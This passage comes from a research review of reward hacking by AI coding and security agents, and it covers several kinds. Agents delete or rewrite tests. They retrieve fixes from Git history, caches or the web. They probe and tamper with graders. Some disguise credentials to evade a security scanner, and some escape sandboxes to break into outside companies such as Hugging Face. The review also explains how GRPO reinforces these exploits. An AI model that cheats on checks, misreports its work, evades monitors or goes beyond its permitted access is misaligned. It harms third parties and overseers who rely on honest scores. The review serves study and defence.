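| Deleted test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

A heuristic solution works on many inputs but does not solve the problem in general. It might search every possibility for small inputs and return zero for large ones, because zero is usually correct. Gabor and colleagues classify this as undesirable but not as reward hacking, since it could be an agent's best effort. That decision matters most for Claude Code, whose reward hacking rate would rise from 2.1% to 22.8% if heuristics counted.

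Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine ambiguous problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. The increase is large, though the sample is tiny, and it fits the *ImpossibleBench* finding that models often use exploits when the tests contradict the task.

Gabor and colleagues compared three ways to detect cheating. They withheld 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and ran these after the agent finished. They checked whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files. They also gave a judge model the problem statement and the final solution, and asked it to classify the solution as reward hacking, heuristic or legitimate. Human reviewers then examined the cases that any method flagged.

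The held-out tests worked fairly well against hard-coding. No solution with hard-coded answers to an unambiguous problem passed both the visible and held-out tests. But three heuristic solutions from Claude Code passed both, because the tests covered too few of the possible inputs. The held-out tests also wrongly flagged some honest solutions, each of which failed only one held-out test.

Edit detection reliably caught changes to the files, but a change did not always mean the solution was wrong. In several runs, Gemini CLI deleted the testing script after writing a correct solution. The researchers attribute this to training that encouraged it to clean up after itself. In another run, it modified the script before its final test, but its solution also passed the original version. The researchers counted that edit as reward hacking and the deletions as a separate kind of misbehaviour.

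The model judges performed best on the unambiguous problems. GPT-4.1 and an October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors that the researchers found, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate solution, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases of reward hacking. Only 12 of the 308 submissions, which came from Codex and Claude Code, contained confirmed reward hacking, too few to rank the better judges reliably. The researchers only spot-checked the unflagged submissions, so some exploits may have escaped both the judges and the spot checks. The judges received only the problem and the final solution, so they could not see changes to the testing script, and a grader in this setting would still need a way to detect those edits.

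The judges' success may not extend to larger codebases. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to identify cheating in the *ImpossibleBench* transcripts. The two models caught 86–89% of it on the contest problems, but on the repository tasks Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%. For example, Opus 4 accepted the claim about backward compatibility although the code contradicted the task. A change spread across several files can have many legitimate purposes, so a false explanation is harder to reject without understanding the project.

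Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models with one standard scaffold, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 2026 models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They found no significant change in reward hacking over time across all ten models, although the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. Newer models also solved more of the problems, so they had fewer occasions to cheat. The researchers could not rule out that reward hacking had moved to harder tasks.

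### How training teaches test exploits

METR's evaluations did not reward o3 for its scores, so they could not have taught it to cheat. METR interprets the cheating as a habit o3 learned in training, where similar actions had earned reward. Training a model in a vulnerable environment can directly test part of this explanation.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studies a model that can overwrite `run_tests`, the function that checks its answer. During and after training, the model sometimes made the function return immediately without checking anything. It also wrote tests that expected its own wrong answers, printed test values without comparing them, and defined a checking function that never raised an error. Some replacements looked like real test suites but included only the easiest cases from the problem statement.

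The researchers compared the model's version of `run_tests` with a separate evaluation that the model could not overwrite. They counted an episode as reward hacking when the solution passed the model's tests but failed the separate evaluation. They separately counted episodes in which the model overwrote the function but also solved the task correctly. These episodes would have earned reward anyway, but they still reinforced the habit of replacing the tests.

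*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses the 103 contest problems from *ImpossibleBench* as a training environment. The researchers made the tests incorrect and left two exploits open: calling `sys.exit(0)` before any check, and special-casing the test inputs. Because a correct solution fails, training reinforces mainly these shortcuts. For comparison, they also trained models with both exploits closed. Following a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, they told the models about the exploits in advance, so the experiment cannot show whether the models would have discovered them on their own.

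In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used a setup closer to commercial practice. They trained a large Anthropic model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable, and the model learned to reward hack. They regard the experiment as a plausible proxy for a real training run without Anthropic's usual efforts to prevent and detect cheating. Because they selected vulnerable environments, the result doesn't measure how common such environments are.

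Anthropic's ordinary training has also produced some of this behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes a review that used a model to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training. In some episodes, Opus 5 edited or deleted tests and checks to pass. The review does not report how often this happened, and its clearest concern was overconfident answers that Opus 5's own reasoning did not support.

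METR cites experiments by Baker and colleagues, among others, as evidence that strongly penalizing a model when a monitor notices these exploits can lead it to evade the monitor instead of giving up reward hacking. METR suggests using the monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring program, so that the model gains nothing by hiding them.

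## Finding the answer instead of working it out

An agent can also leave the tests alone and look for a solution that someone has already written. The grader still works as designed, running the right tests on a correct program and returning a reward of 1. Held-out tests catch most special-casing, but a copied fix should pass them too. Only the trajectory shows that the agent copied, and a terminal reward is based only on the final result.

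The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this *solution contamination* in *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* (2025). The agent solves a task using information that the evaluator did not intend it to have and that it would not have in the real situation the test imitates. In training-data contamination, the model instead saw the benchmark during training.

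### Where a fix survives

Repository tasks are prone to this exploit because most of them reset a real project to its state before a fix. The fix still exists, and copies of it may remain where the agent can access them.

The most likely place to find the answer is the project's own version history. Git, the program that keeps this history, stores each saved version as a *commit* and uses branches and tags as named pointers to commits. Gui explains that when a pointer is moved or deleted, the commits behind it stay on disk until a clean-up routine removes them, and by default that routine keeps recent ones. A builder who downloads a whole project and resets it to an old commit can therefore leave the later fix where an agent can retrieve it with one or two commands. Even if no branch or tag leads to the fix, the agent can list Git's stored objects directly.

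Other files can also hold the answer. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes training one model on coding, terminal and office tasks, reports that agents recovered code from build directories, second copies of the source, packaged releases and a package manager's cache. The public web usually has the project's current code and the discussion of the bug. The model may also have memorized the fix during training, and no change to the sandbox can undo that.

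A benchmark built from a company's own code can leak solutions in the same way. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes a benchmark that the software company Superconductor built from changes to its own product. Agents recovered solutions through the Git history, GitHub's command-line tool and the pull requests in which developers had proposed the changes.

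### From a search to a copied patch

SWE-bench Verified rewinds each project to an earlier point in its history. In 2025, users reported that agents were reading commits made after that point. The SWE-bench team already had code to remove this later history, but it missed some, and the team fixed the code.

The same loophole affected other benchmarks. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe how the AI company Poolside encountered it while training its Laguna M.1 model. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer repository tasks, jumped 20% to about 64%, which would have put it ahead of much larger models at the top of the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks didn't jump similarly, so the team suspected reward hacking and read the trajectories.

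One of them concerns Ansible, a tool for automating server administration. The agent had to change how Ansible converts configuration values from one type to another. At step 18, it searched the commit messages on every branch and tag for `ensure_type`, the name of a relevant function, and wrote that it hoped to find a reference implementation. The search returned a recent commit that matched the task. The agent listed the files changed in that commit at step 19 and printed the whole change at step 20, which gave it the fix. All three commands were read-only, and a programmer might use them in ordinary work.

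Adams and colleagues removed the commit history outside the current branch, but agents turned to the network. One tried to download the Django repository with part of its history and search it for relevant commits. Another tried to download a packaged release of Astropy, an astronomy library, to read the file it was meant to fix. Both commands failed, but agents sometimes succeeded when they searched web archives, package registries and other code-hosting sites. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the set-up and grading software installed dependencies from it, and because an agent can have a good reason to read a dependency's source code.

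Zhang and colleagues observed their model being rewarded during training for retrieving existing solutions. On a Django task, it used `git show` to display the later fix, then changed the target function and checked the result. In CodeWorld, a set of tasks that require new features, it copied an implementation from `build/lib`, which held files from an earlier build, to where it was supposed to write its own code. On a similar task from the benchmark FeatureBench, it copied the code from a parallel source directory and then had to fix the import errors.

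In one early training run, the model used exposed implementations in 12.33% of all CodeWorld trajectories but in 42.84% of those that earned reward, so the training signal favoured using them. Zhang and colleagues then removed the leaks they had identified.

### How often agents retrieve the fix

CAISI reported low rates of this kind of cheating in 2025. It used a language model to search old evaluation logs, and human reviewers confirmed each successful case. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the code and used it to pass. CAISI found no successful cases by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or the other two models it checked. Opus 4 opened some future commits, but never the official fix for its own task. On Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which the agent must recover a secret string, GPT-5 solved three by finding answers online, and o3 solved one the same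 way. The search tool may have missed other cases.

Audits from 2026 found far more. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, three times per task, after deleting future commits and tags from the containers. Each model worked with the network open, with the network closed, and with an added instruction to write an original solution. The instruction banned upstream code, future commits, local caches and recall from training data. Each of the three models then read every trajectory, including its own, and they voted on whether the agent had tried to obtain an outside solution and whether what it found had helped.

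| Model | Condition | Attempted | Succeeded | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Network open | 60.7% | 43.8% | 80.6% |
| | Network closed | 58.7% | 25.2% | 71.2% |
| | Network open, with instruction | 14.2% | 6.0% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Network open | 84.7% | 71.2% | 87.7% |
| | Network closed | 83.3% | 23.9% | 75.1% |
| | Network open, with instruction | 9.8% | 4.2% | 75.3% |
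| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Network open | 90.1% | 79.2% | 89.6% |
| | Network closed | 91.0% | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| | Network open, with instruction | 13.8% | 8.9% | 76.9% |

Closing the network barely changed how often agents looked for a solution, but it cut how often they found one. In almost every remaining success, the agent wrote code it claimed to remember from the real project. Searches of the local Git history never succeeded, because the researchers had cleaned it.

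The share of runs that used a retrieved solution overstates how much the models depended on one. With the network open, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next used a shortcut to pass in 72.1% of its runs. When it was told to work independently, its solve rate fell by 12.7 percentage points, to 76.9%. On most tasks, it seems to have copied an answer it could have worked out.

Results from SWE-Bench Pro follow the same pattern. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, or about 55% of all runs. When Cursor sealed the Git history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the benchmark, lowered one leading model's score by 21.48 points. These drops are large enough to change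 leaderboard rankings, but they are much smaller than the share of answers that agents copied.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original tasks, Ludwig and colleagues found that agents with network access tried shortcuts in 55.5% to 89.1% of runs but succeeded in only 6.2% to 17.4%. The agents evidently searched out of habit, whether or not a solution was available.

The effect of the originality instruction is less certain than the table suggests. Two of the researchers labelled 400 of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's trajectories by hand and agreed with the model judges on 87.8% of attempts. But they found successful shortcuts in 33% of the sampled runs with the instruction and an open network, while the judges found them in 10%. The sample favoured tasks whose outcome varied between conditions, so 33% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The researchers still found a large drop from the 88% they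 measured without the instruction, but it was smaller than the drop the judges found.

Memory may explain part of the disagreement. The judges identify recall mainly from the agent's written reasoning, where it might mention remembering how the project fixed the bug. An agent told not to use its memory could stop mentioning the memory and still write the remembered code.

### Searching an empty sandbox

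Gui tested what agents do when the environment contains no answer. The 20 tasks come from three large projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui chose tasks that models solved on some attempts and failed on others, so the tasks were near the limit of the models' ability. The sandbox had no network access and no trace of later commits. It was read-only, so the agents could study the code and propose a fix but not edit or test anything.

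Gui sorts the searches into three levels of severity. The least serious is looking for the fix in commits made after the starting point, or trying to fetch it from the live project. The next is reading Git's raw storage to recover commits that no branch or tag points to. The most serious is leaving the repository to search the rest of the disk for newer source code or hidden tests, or probing the sandbox's limits.

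DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went through all three on a Linux task about a fault that occurs when a network module unloads. It looked for kernel source code in the system directories and searched the disk for another copy of the file it had to fix. It found that the repository had been cloned from a temporary folder, reasoned that benchmarks are often built this way, and checked whether the original still held later commits. It also listed unreachable objects in Git's storage, tried to contact the kernel's public website and searched the package caches. When all of these failed, it wrote its own plan. GLM-5.3 Flash searched less on an FFmpeg task. It recalled that the project had fixed the bug, tried to download the current source, checked whether the network was really down, looked for other branches and then worked out a fix by analysis.

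More models tended to try to find the answer when the task was harder. The only two tasks where none tried were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label to an image format. Gui says that agents usually begin honestly and search the history when they get stuck, and argues that they learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers. The *MACO-RL* results show that using such leaks does get rewarded. But Gui did not have access to the models' training, so the explanation is an inference.

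Some of the behaviour Gui counts may be innocent. The most severe category includes listing installed libraries and headers, which a programmer might do to see what the code depends on. Gui accepts this explanation for one task, a build failure, where every model queried the installed packages. The agents also couldn't run or change anything, so searching was one of the few things they could do when they got stuck.

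Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing suspicious on the other 19 tasks, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported. Cursor's audit of the same model makes this conclusion hard to accept. The two studies used different tasks and scaffolds, and Cursor's agents had a real history and a working network to search. Opus 4.8 may use solutions it finds easily but not search for hidden ones. If so, tests in an empty sandbox would understate its reward hacking.

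### Solutions planted in plain view

Studies of trajectories depend on someone's judgement about what an agent was trying to do. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) avoid this in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* by planting the answers. They took the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and added an `admin` folder to each agent's working directory, containing the reference solution and the tests. Software in the container records every time an agent reads or writes one of these files.

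The researchers ran five models on every task under five conditions. The first used the original task prompt. The other four each added one thing to it, either a warning that the environment might contain a way to hack the task, a warning that it might leak information, an instruction not to access solution or test files, or an instruction not to read the contents of `admin`. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed a planted file.

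| Model | No warning | Possible hack | Possible leak | No solution or test files | No reading `admin` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the models, a vague warning cut the rate roughly in half, and a warning about leaked information brought it below 6%. Roth and colleagues regard the vague warning as the most realistic condition, since a designer who knew about a specific leak would close it. With that warning, four of the five models still opened the files in 12% to 25% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often with the vague warning than without it, but each model attempted each task only once per condition, so the increase could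 be chance. Its 16.3% rate under a direct ban is harder to attribute to chance.

The first column is weaker evidence of cheating. Roth and colleagues describe a README file in the folder as a sign that agents should stay out, but it only explains what the solutions and tests are for. An agent with no other instructions broke no stated rule by opening them. The monitoring also records only access, so an agent that searched every file in its working directory for a keyword could trigger it without using the planted files. It misses any exploit that does not involve those files.

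Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, which agrees with Gui's finding, but the timing does not. In the runs with the vague warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the trajectory, well before most agents could have exhausted an honest approach. An agent that lists its working directory sees the `admin` folder at once, but it has to search for a deleted commit. Frustration may drive the long searches that Gui recorded, but it isn't needed when the answer is easy to find.

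How often a model retrieves answers is also a poor predictor of how often it special-cases tests. Roth and colleagues ran four of the five models on *ImpossibleBench*, where the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks, and on *EvilGenie*, where they cheated on at most 2%. Of these four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on *ImpossibleBench*.

### When looking something up is legitimate

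Programmers read a project's history and search the web every day, and nobody calls it cheating. If a later release already fixes a bug, applying that fix is usually better engineering than writing a new one. Adams and colleagues consider web search vital for an agent and do not want a benchmark to forbid it, because the benchmark would then measure an agent that nobody uses.

CAISI has a strong reply for benchmarks made from old bugs. A programmer who meets a new bug cannot look up a fix that hasn't been written yet. An agent that copies the later fix relies on something available only because the task recreates an old bug, so its score does not predict how it would do on a bug that is still open. The same reply applies to training, where the policy is supposed to learn to repair code but instead learns to search for the repair.

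Researchers who agree on this principle apply it differently. Gui treats `git log --all`, which lists commits on every branch, as routine, and treats recall from training as honest because the knowledge was in the model before the task began. Ludwig and colleagues count both as exploits. With the network closed, their judges found successful shortcuts in 34.0% of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's runs on SWE-bench Multilingual, but nearly all of these relied on memory, so the rate would be close to zero under Gui's definition.

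The effect of instructions suggests that models often treat lookup as allowed until someone says otherwise. This and some of what the agents wrote support a charitable reading of the runs without a rule. In one run with no warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read a test file containing the full reference solution, and offered to redo the task without it. A user who only wanted a working program could be satisfied with that, but a training environment that scores only whether tests pass would reward the run with or without the disclosure.

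The charitable interpretation fails once the task contains a rule that the agent has understood. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of `admin`, but it ran the solution script in that folder, reasoning that the ban covered reading but not running. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given only the vague warning, considered whether using the reference solution would count as a hack and decided it was a valid way to solve the problem.

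Poolside responded by adding a sentence to its prompts that forbids task-specific online solutions and solutions copied from elsewhere in the Git project. In early tests this reduced retrieval but did not end it. It also made clear which behaviour the company could fairly penalise, though not in every case. On a Terminal-Bench task called `path-tracing-reverse`, Poolside's agent searched for similar problems and found smallpt, a short rendering program, on its author's website. The program had inspired the task but was not its solution, and Adams and colleagues could not say whether the agent had cheated or had done what a good engineer does with a familiar problem.

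## When the route to a better score leaves the sandbox

An agent that downloads a published fix usually does so over a connection its environment allows. But agents have also used general-purpose tools to cross boundaries that their designers assumed would hold, sometimes reaching the systems of outside companies. Not all of these cases are reward hacking, because an agent that leaves its sandbox while honestly trying to do its task exceeds its permitted scope but does not obtain a score it did not earn. The causes include an open network path, a long run, a large group of agents, and a model skilled enough to find its own way out.

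### A broken exercise in 2024

In 2024, OpenAI reported an early case from tests of its reasoning model o1-preview on capture-the-flag exercises, where a contestant must break into a system and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes how the container holding the target failed to start, so the model scanned the network, found the service that manages containers and started the exercise itself. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a configuration error had exposed that service, and the model used it to launch a modified version of the target that revealed the flag immediately.

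This was reward hacking, because the flag was supposed to prove that the model had broken into the target, and o1-preview got it without doing so. The exposed service was the main cause. It took only one agent, and neither account describes a long effort to get in. The broken exercise also contributed, since it left the model with no target to attack as intended.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent has to retrieve a flag by exploiting a specified vulnerability in software that runs in a separate container. The agents were told that any other approach would fail. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it applies to public products, to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the incident ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained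 for persistence and for collaboration between agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI hosted internally so that containers would not have to contact public ones. Many containers shared one copy. The closed-world assumption was that agents would only fetch packages from the repository, but they could also write to it, which let supposedly separate agents exchange messages. Agents also reached the internet through previously unknown security flaws in Artifactory.

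Agents had begun using Artifactory this way in May, during training. One agent needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking others to upload it. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the repository, and on July 4 their traffic brought it down. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaw the agents had used and resumed the tests on July 7. The incident response managers did not yet realise how much the agents were communicating.

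Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes tests that launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. About 1,200 of the agents used a message board that one of them set up on July 8, and by July 13 they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

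The agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet on July 10 and broke into the company's systems the next day. They ran code on 41 of its production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20.

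### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for benchmark answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's August report has the same emphasis, describing agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the grader worked.

Their explanation starts with a cheat the agents already had. Within an hour of the first message on the board, one agent proposed a way to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything. Greenblatt (2026), in a separate summary of the investigation, dates the universal cheat to within four hours. The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, however, and believed the grader would also read their transcripts to check that they had used the specified vulnerability. They called an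 agent "poisoned" if it had seen its calculated flag, because the flag then appeared in its transcript.

For the next few days, much of the work on the board went into defeating this check. Some agents tried to replace their targets with easier versions, while others tried to alter their transcripts or tamper with the grader. They hoped to learn how the grader made its decisions from records of other ExploitGym runs stored on Hugging Face.

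OpenAI had not implemented the check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents attacked another company to get around a defence they had only read about in a paper, when they could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they had already calculated. A designer who lists only the real grader's weaknesses could miss this kind of behaviour.

Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, a classifier found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of other runs. An agent could have both motives, so the figures also partly support OpenAI's account. The stronger reason to accept the investigators' view is that many agents were already confident their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no genuine solution to steal.

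The ranking of motives is less certain than the number of agents involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to inspect its classifications closely. They also found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading.

This was attempted reward hacking whether the agents meant to copy a solution or to fool the grader. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the break-in was outside their permitted scope. It did not itself earn any reward, and Wijk and colleagues saw no agent find a general way past the imagined check. The investigators did not closely examine the agents' final submissions, so the success rate is unknown.

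### Path, skill, time and numbers

The attack depended on the shared repository, which the agents used as a message board and as their first route to the internet. But this route was much harder to use than the one o1-preview found. OpenAI had closed one flaw in early July, and the agents found another that nobody had known about. A less skilled model with the same access could probably have done little more than install packages and leave messages.

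Time mattered too, particularly on tasks with no intended solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken with the specified vulnerability. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

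The agent that started the main board discovered that it could write to the repository and spent about seven hours probing this ability and working on its task. It then concluded that the task was impossible and posted a request for help. A short run would have ended before that point, and an agent with a solvable task might never have needed help. The relation between reasoning and participation could therefore partly reflect how quickly agents with solvable tasks finish.

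Having many agents made some exploits possible that more time alone would not have. A lone agent has stopped by the time the grader runs, so it cannot use anything revealed during grading. On the message board, agents near the end of their budgets volunteered to leave behind small programs that would report on the grader once it started. One of these programs revealed the beginning of the command that ran the grader, and later agents used this to target their own attempts more precisely. Other agents agreed to run experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks.

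The board also let work continue from one episode to the next. The agent that founded it passed its notes to a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others. A strict limit on each run would not have erased those notes. Agents also recruited one another. Of the 533 that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. Wijk and colleagues caution that some of this coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped them.

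Access, skill, time and numbers do not explain why the agents were so willing to cheat. OpenAI reviewed the training behind its internal research model and found that cheating and attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure became more common as training went on. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way into the environment that held the library, copied the code and earned the reward.

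In preliminary tests, OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the scaffold and standing instructions from its public products. OpenAI ran these tests itself, on an evaluation it built after the incident. If the result holds up, agents can have the ability and the time to leave a sandbox and still rarely do so.

### Persistence without a crowd

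OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes other incidents from limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models hit a restriction in the sandbox, they usually stopped and returned to the user. This model often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around the restriction.

In one case, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the model instead followed the contest's rules, which said to submit results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the submission. Earlier models had given up on that part.

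The model acted outside its permitted scope, and contradictory instructions made this easier. This was not reward hacking, because the improvement was real and any credit the model received was earned. A single agent was able to do this, but only because the sandbox had a weakness. The comparison with earlier models suggests that persistence also mattered, but OpenAI did not test persistence separately from skill, and a more capable model may just be better at finding weaknesses.

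A second case was attempted reward hacking. The model was supposed to solve a problem, but it noticed that other systems had successful private solutions and tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised the credential it was using and told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI does not report whether the model obtained the solutions. The servers held solutions it could try to steal, and when it tried again after being blocked, a failed request became deliberate evasion. An approval system that judges one action at a time can miss such evasion, because each step may look acceptable alone.

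OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember made them follow the rules for longer. A long run can therefore make an agent more likely to forget a restriction, as well as give it more time to test it. But forgetting does not explain why the model disguised the credential, since it described how it was evading the scanner.

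### A connection nobody meant to leave open

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises involving Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access on.

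In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and entered a database containing several hundred rows of production data. An internal test model, also unable to reach its target, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so it was available.

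The open connection was the main cause of all three incidents. The models used basic techniques and did not have to discover a way out, and two of the incidents needed only a single run. Persistence also contributed to the Mythos 5 case, where the model needed an account to publish the package and worked through several failed attempts to get one, including efforts to find money for a phone number.

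These actions exceeded the intended scope, but they were not reward hacking. The models' task was to break into a system by any method, with no limits on where they could look for the flag. They did the kind of work they were assigned, but against the wrong targets, partly because the prompt had misinformed them. The ExploitGym agents, by contrast, knew that their instructions prohibited what they were doing.

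The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The internal model concluded that it had entered a real system and stopped. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and continued anyway. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, a judgement that fits the internal model's run much better than the four by Opus 4.7.

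## How a single reward at the end reinforces exploits

An OpenAI model copied the library it was supposed to recreate and still earned the reward. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but a single reward at the end does not show which of the agent's actions earned it. Working that out is called *credit assignment*. A widely used training method largely avoids this problem by giving every action in a trajectory the same credit, whether it was honest work or the exploit.

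### The same credit for every token

A policy-gradient method changes the model's parameters, θ, so that the actions in high-scoring trajectories become more probable. For a trajectory τ, the update is proportional to

A(τ) · Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | h_t)

Here π_θ(a_t | h_t) is the probability the policy assigns to action a_t after the history h_t, and ∇_θ gives the change in parameters that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The *advantage*, A(τ), is how much better the trajectory scored than expected. The update makes every action in the trajectory more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

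Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) estimates the advantage by having the policy attempt the same task several times. In a group of G attempts with rewards R_1 to R_G, attempt i has the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, explain the appeal of this comparison: it replaces a second model that would estimate the value of each partial attempt, which is expensive to train. *PBSD* (2026), which proposes a finer method, writes out the GRPO update for an agent that takes many turns. The same A_i multiplies every token the agent generated, from its first turn to its last.

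If an agent reads code for 30 steps, deletes a failing test at step 31 and then passes, the reading gets as much credit per token as the deletion. This order seems to be common. Among 314 trajectories with reward hacking, Zheng and colleagues found that agents did legitimate work before they exploited anything. Over many groups, the misplaced credit for reading tends to cancel out, because failed attempts also include reading, and training on those attempts makes reading less likely. The deletion occurs mostly in attempts that pass, so its credit accumulates.

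### Why exploits gain most on hard tasks

Suppose each step of an honest solution succeeds 98% of the time and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of success is then about 67% for a 20-step task (0.98^20) and about 13% for a 100-step task (0.98^100). Real agents can notice and fix mistakes, so their success rate should fall more slowly. But an exploit may need only a few correct steps, however long the task is.

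If seven honest attempts in a group of eight fail and one exploit passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The exploit's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.38. If four of the honest attempts also succeed, the mean rises to 0.625 and the exploit's advantage falls to about +0.77.

| Honest successes among the other seven | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of each honest success | Advantage of each failure |
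|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | – | −0.38 |
| 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | – |

These figures use a standard deviation that divides by G, as does *CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) and some software divide by G − 1 instead. The exploit in the first row would then get +2.47 and each failure −0.35.

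With the 98% reliability above, all seven honest attempts fail in about 37% of groups on the 100-step task and 0.04% on the 20-step task. Averaged over every possible number of honest successes, the exploit's advantage is about 1.95 on the long task and 0.64 on the short one. The exploit gets the same reward of 1 on both tasks, but it is reinforced about three times as strongly on the long one, where honest attempts usually fail.

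If every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that task. If one attempt then succeeds by using an exploit, the group encourages only what the agent did in that attempt. Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning cannot improve a policy that never produces a rewarded attempt. For the same reason, the policy has to find an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. If 1% of attempts use an exploit, about 8% of groups of eight will contain at least one such attempt.

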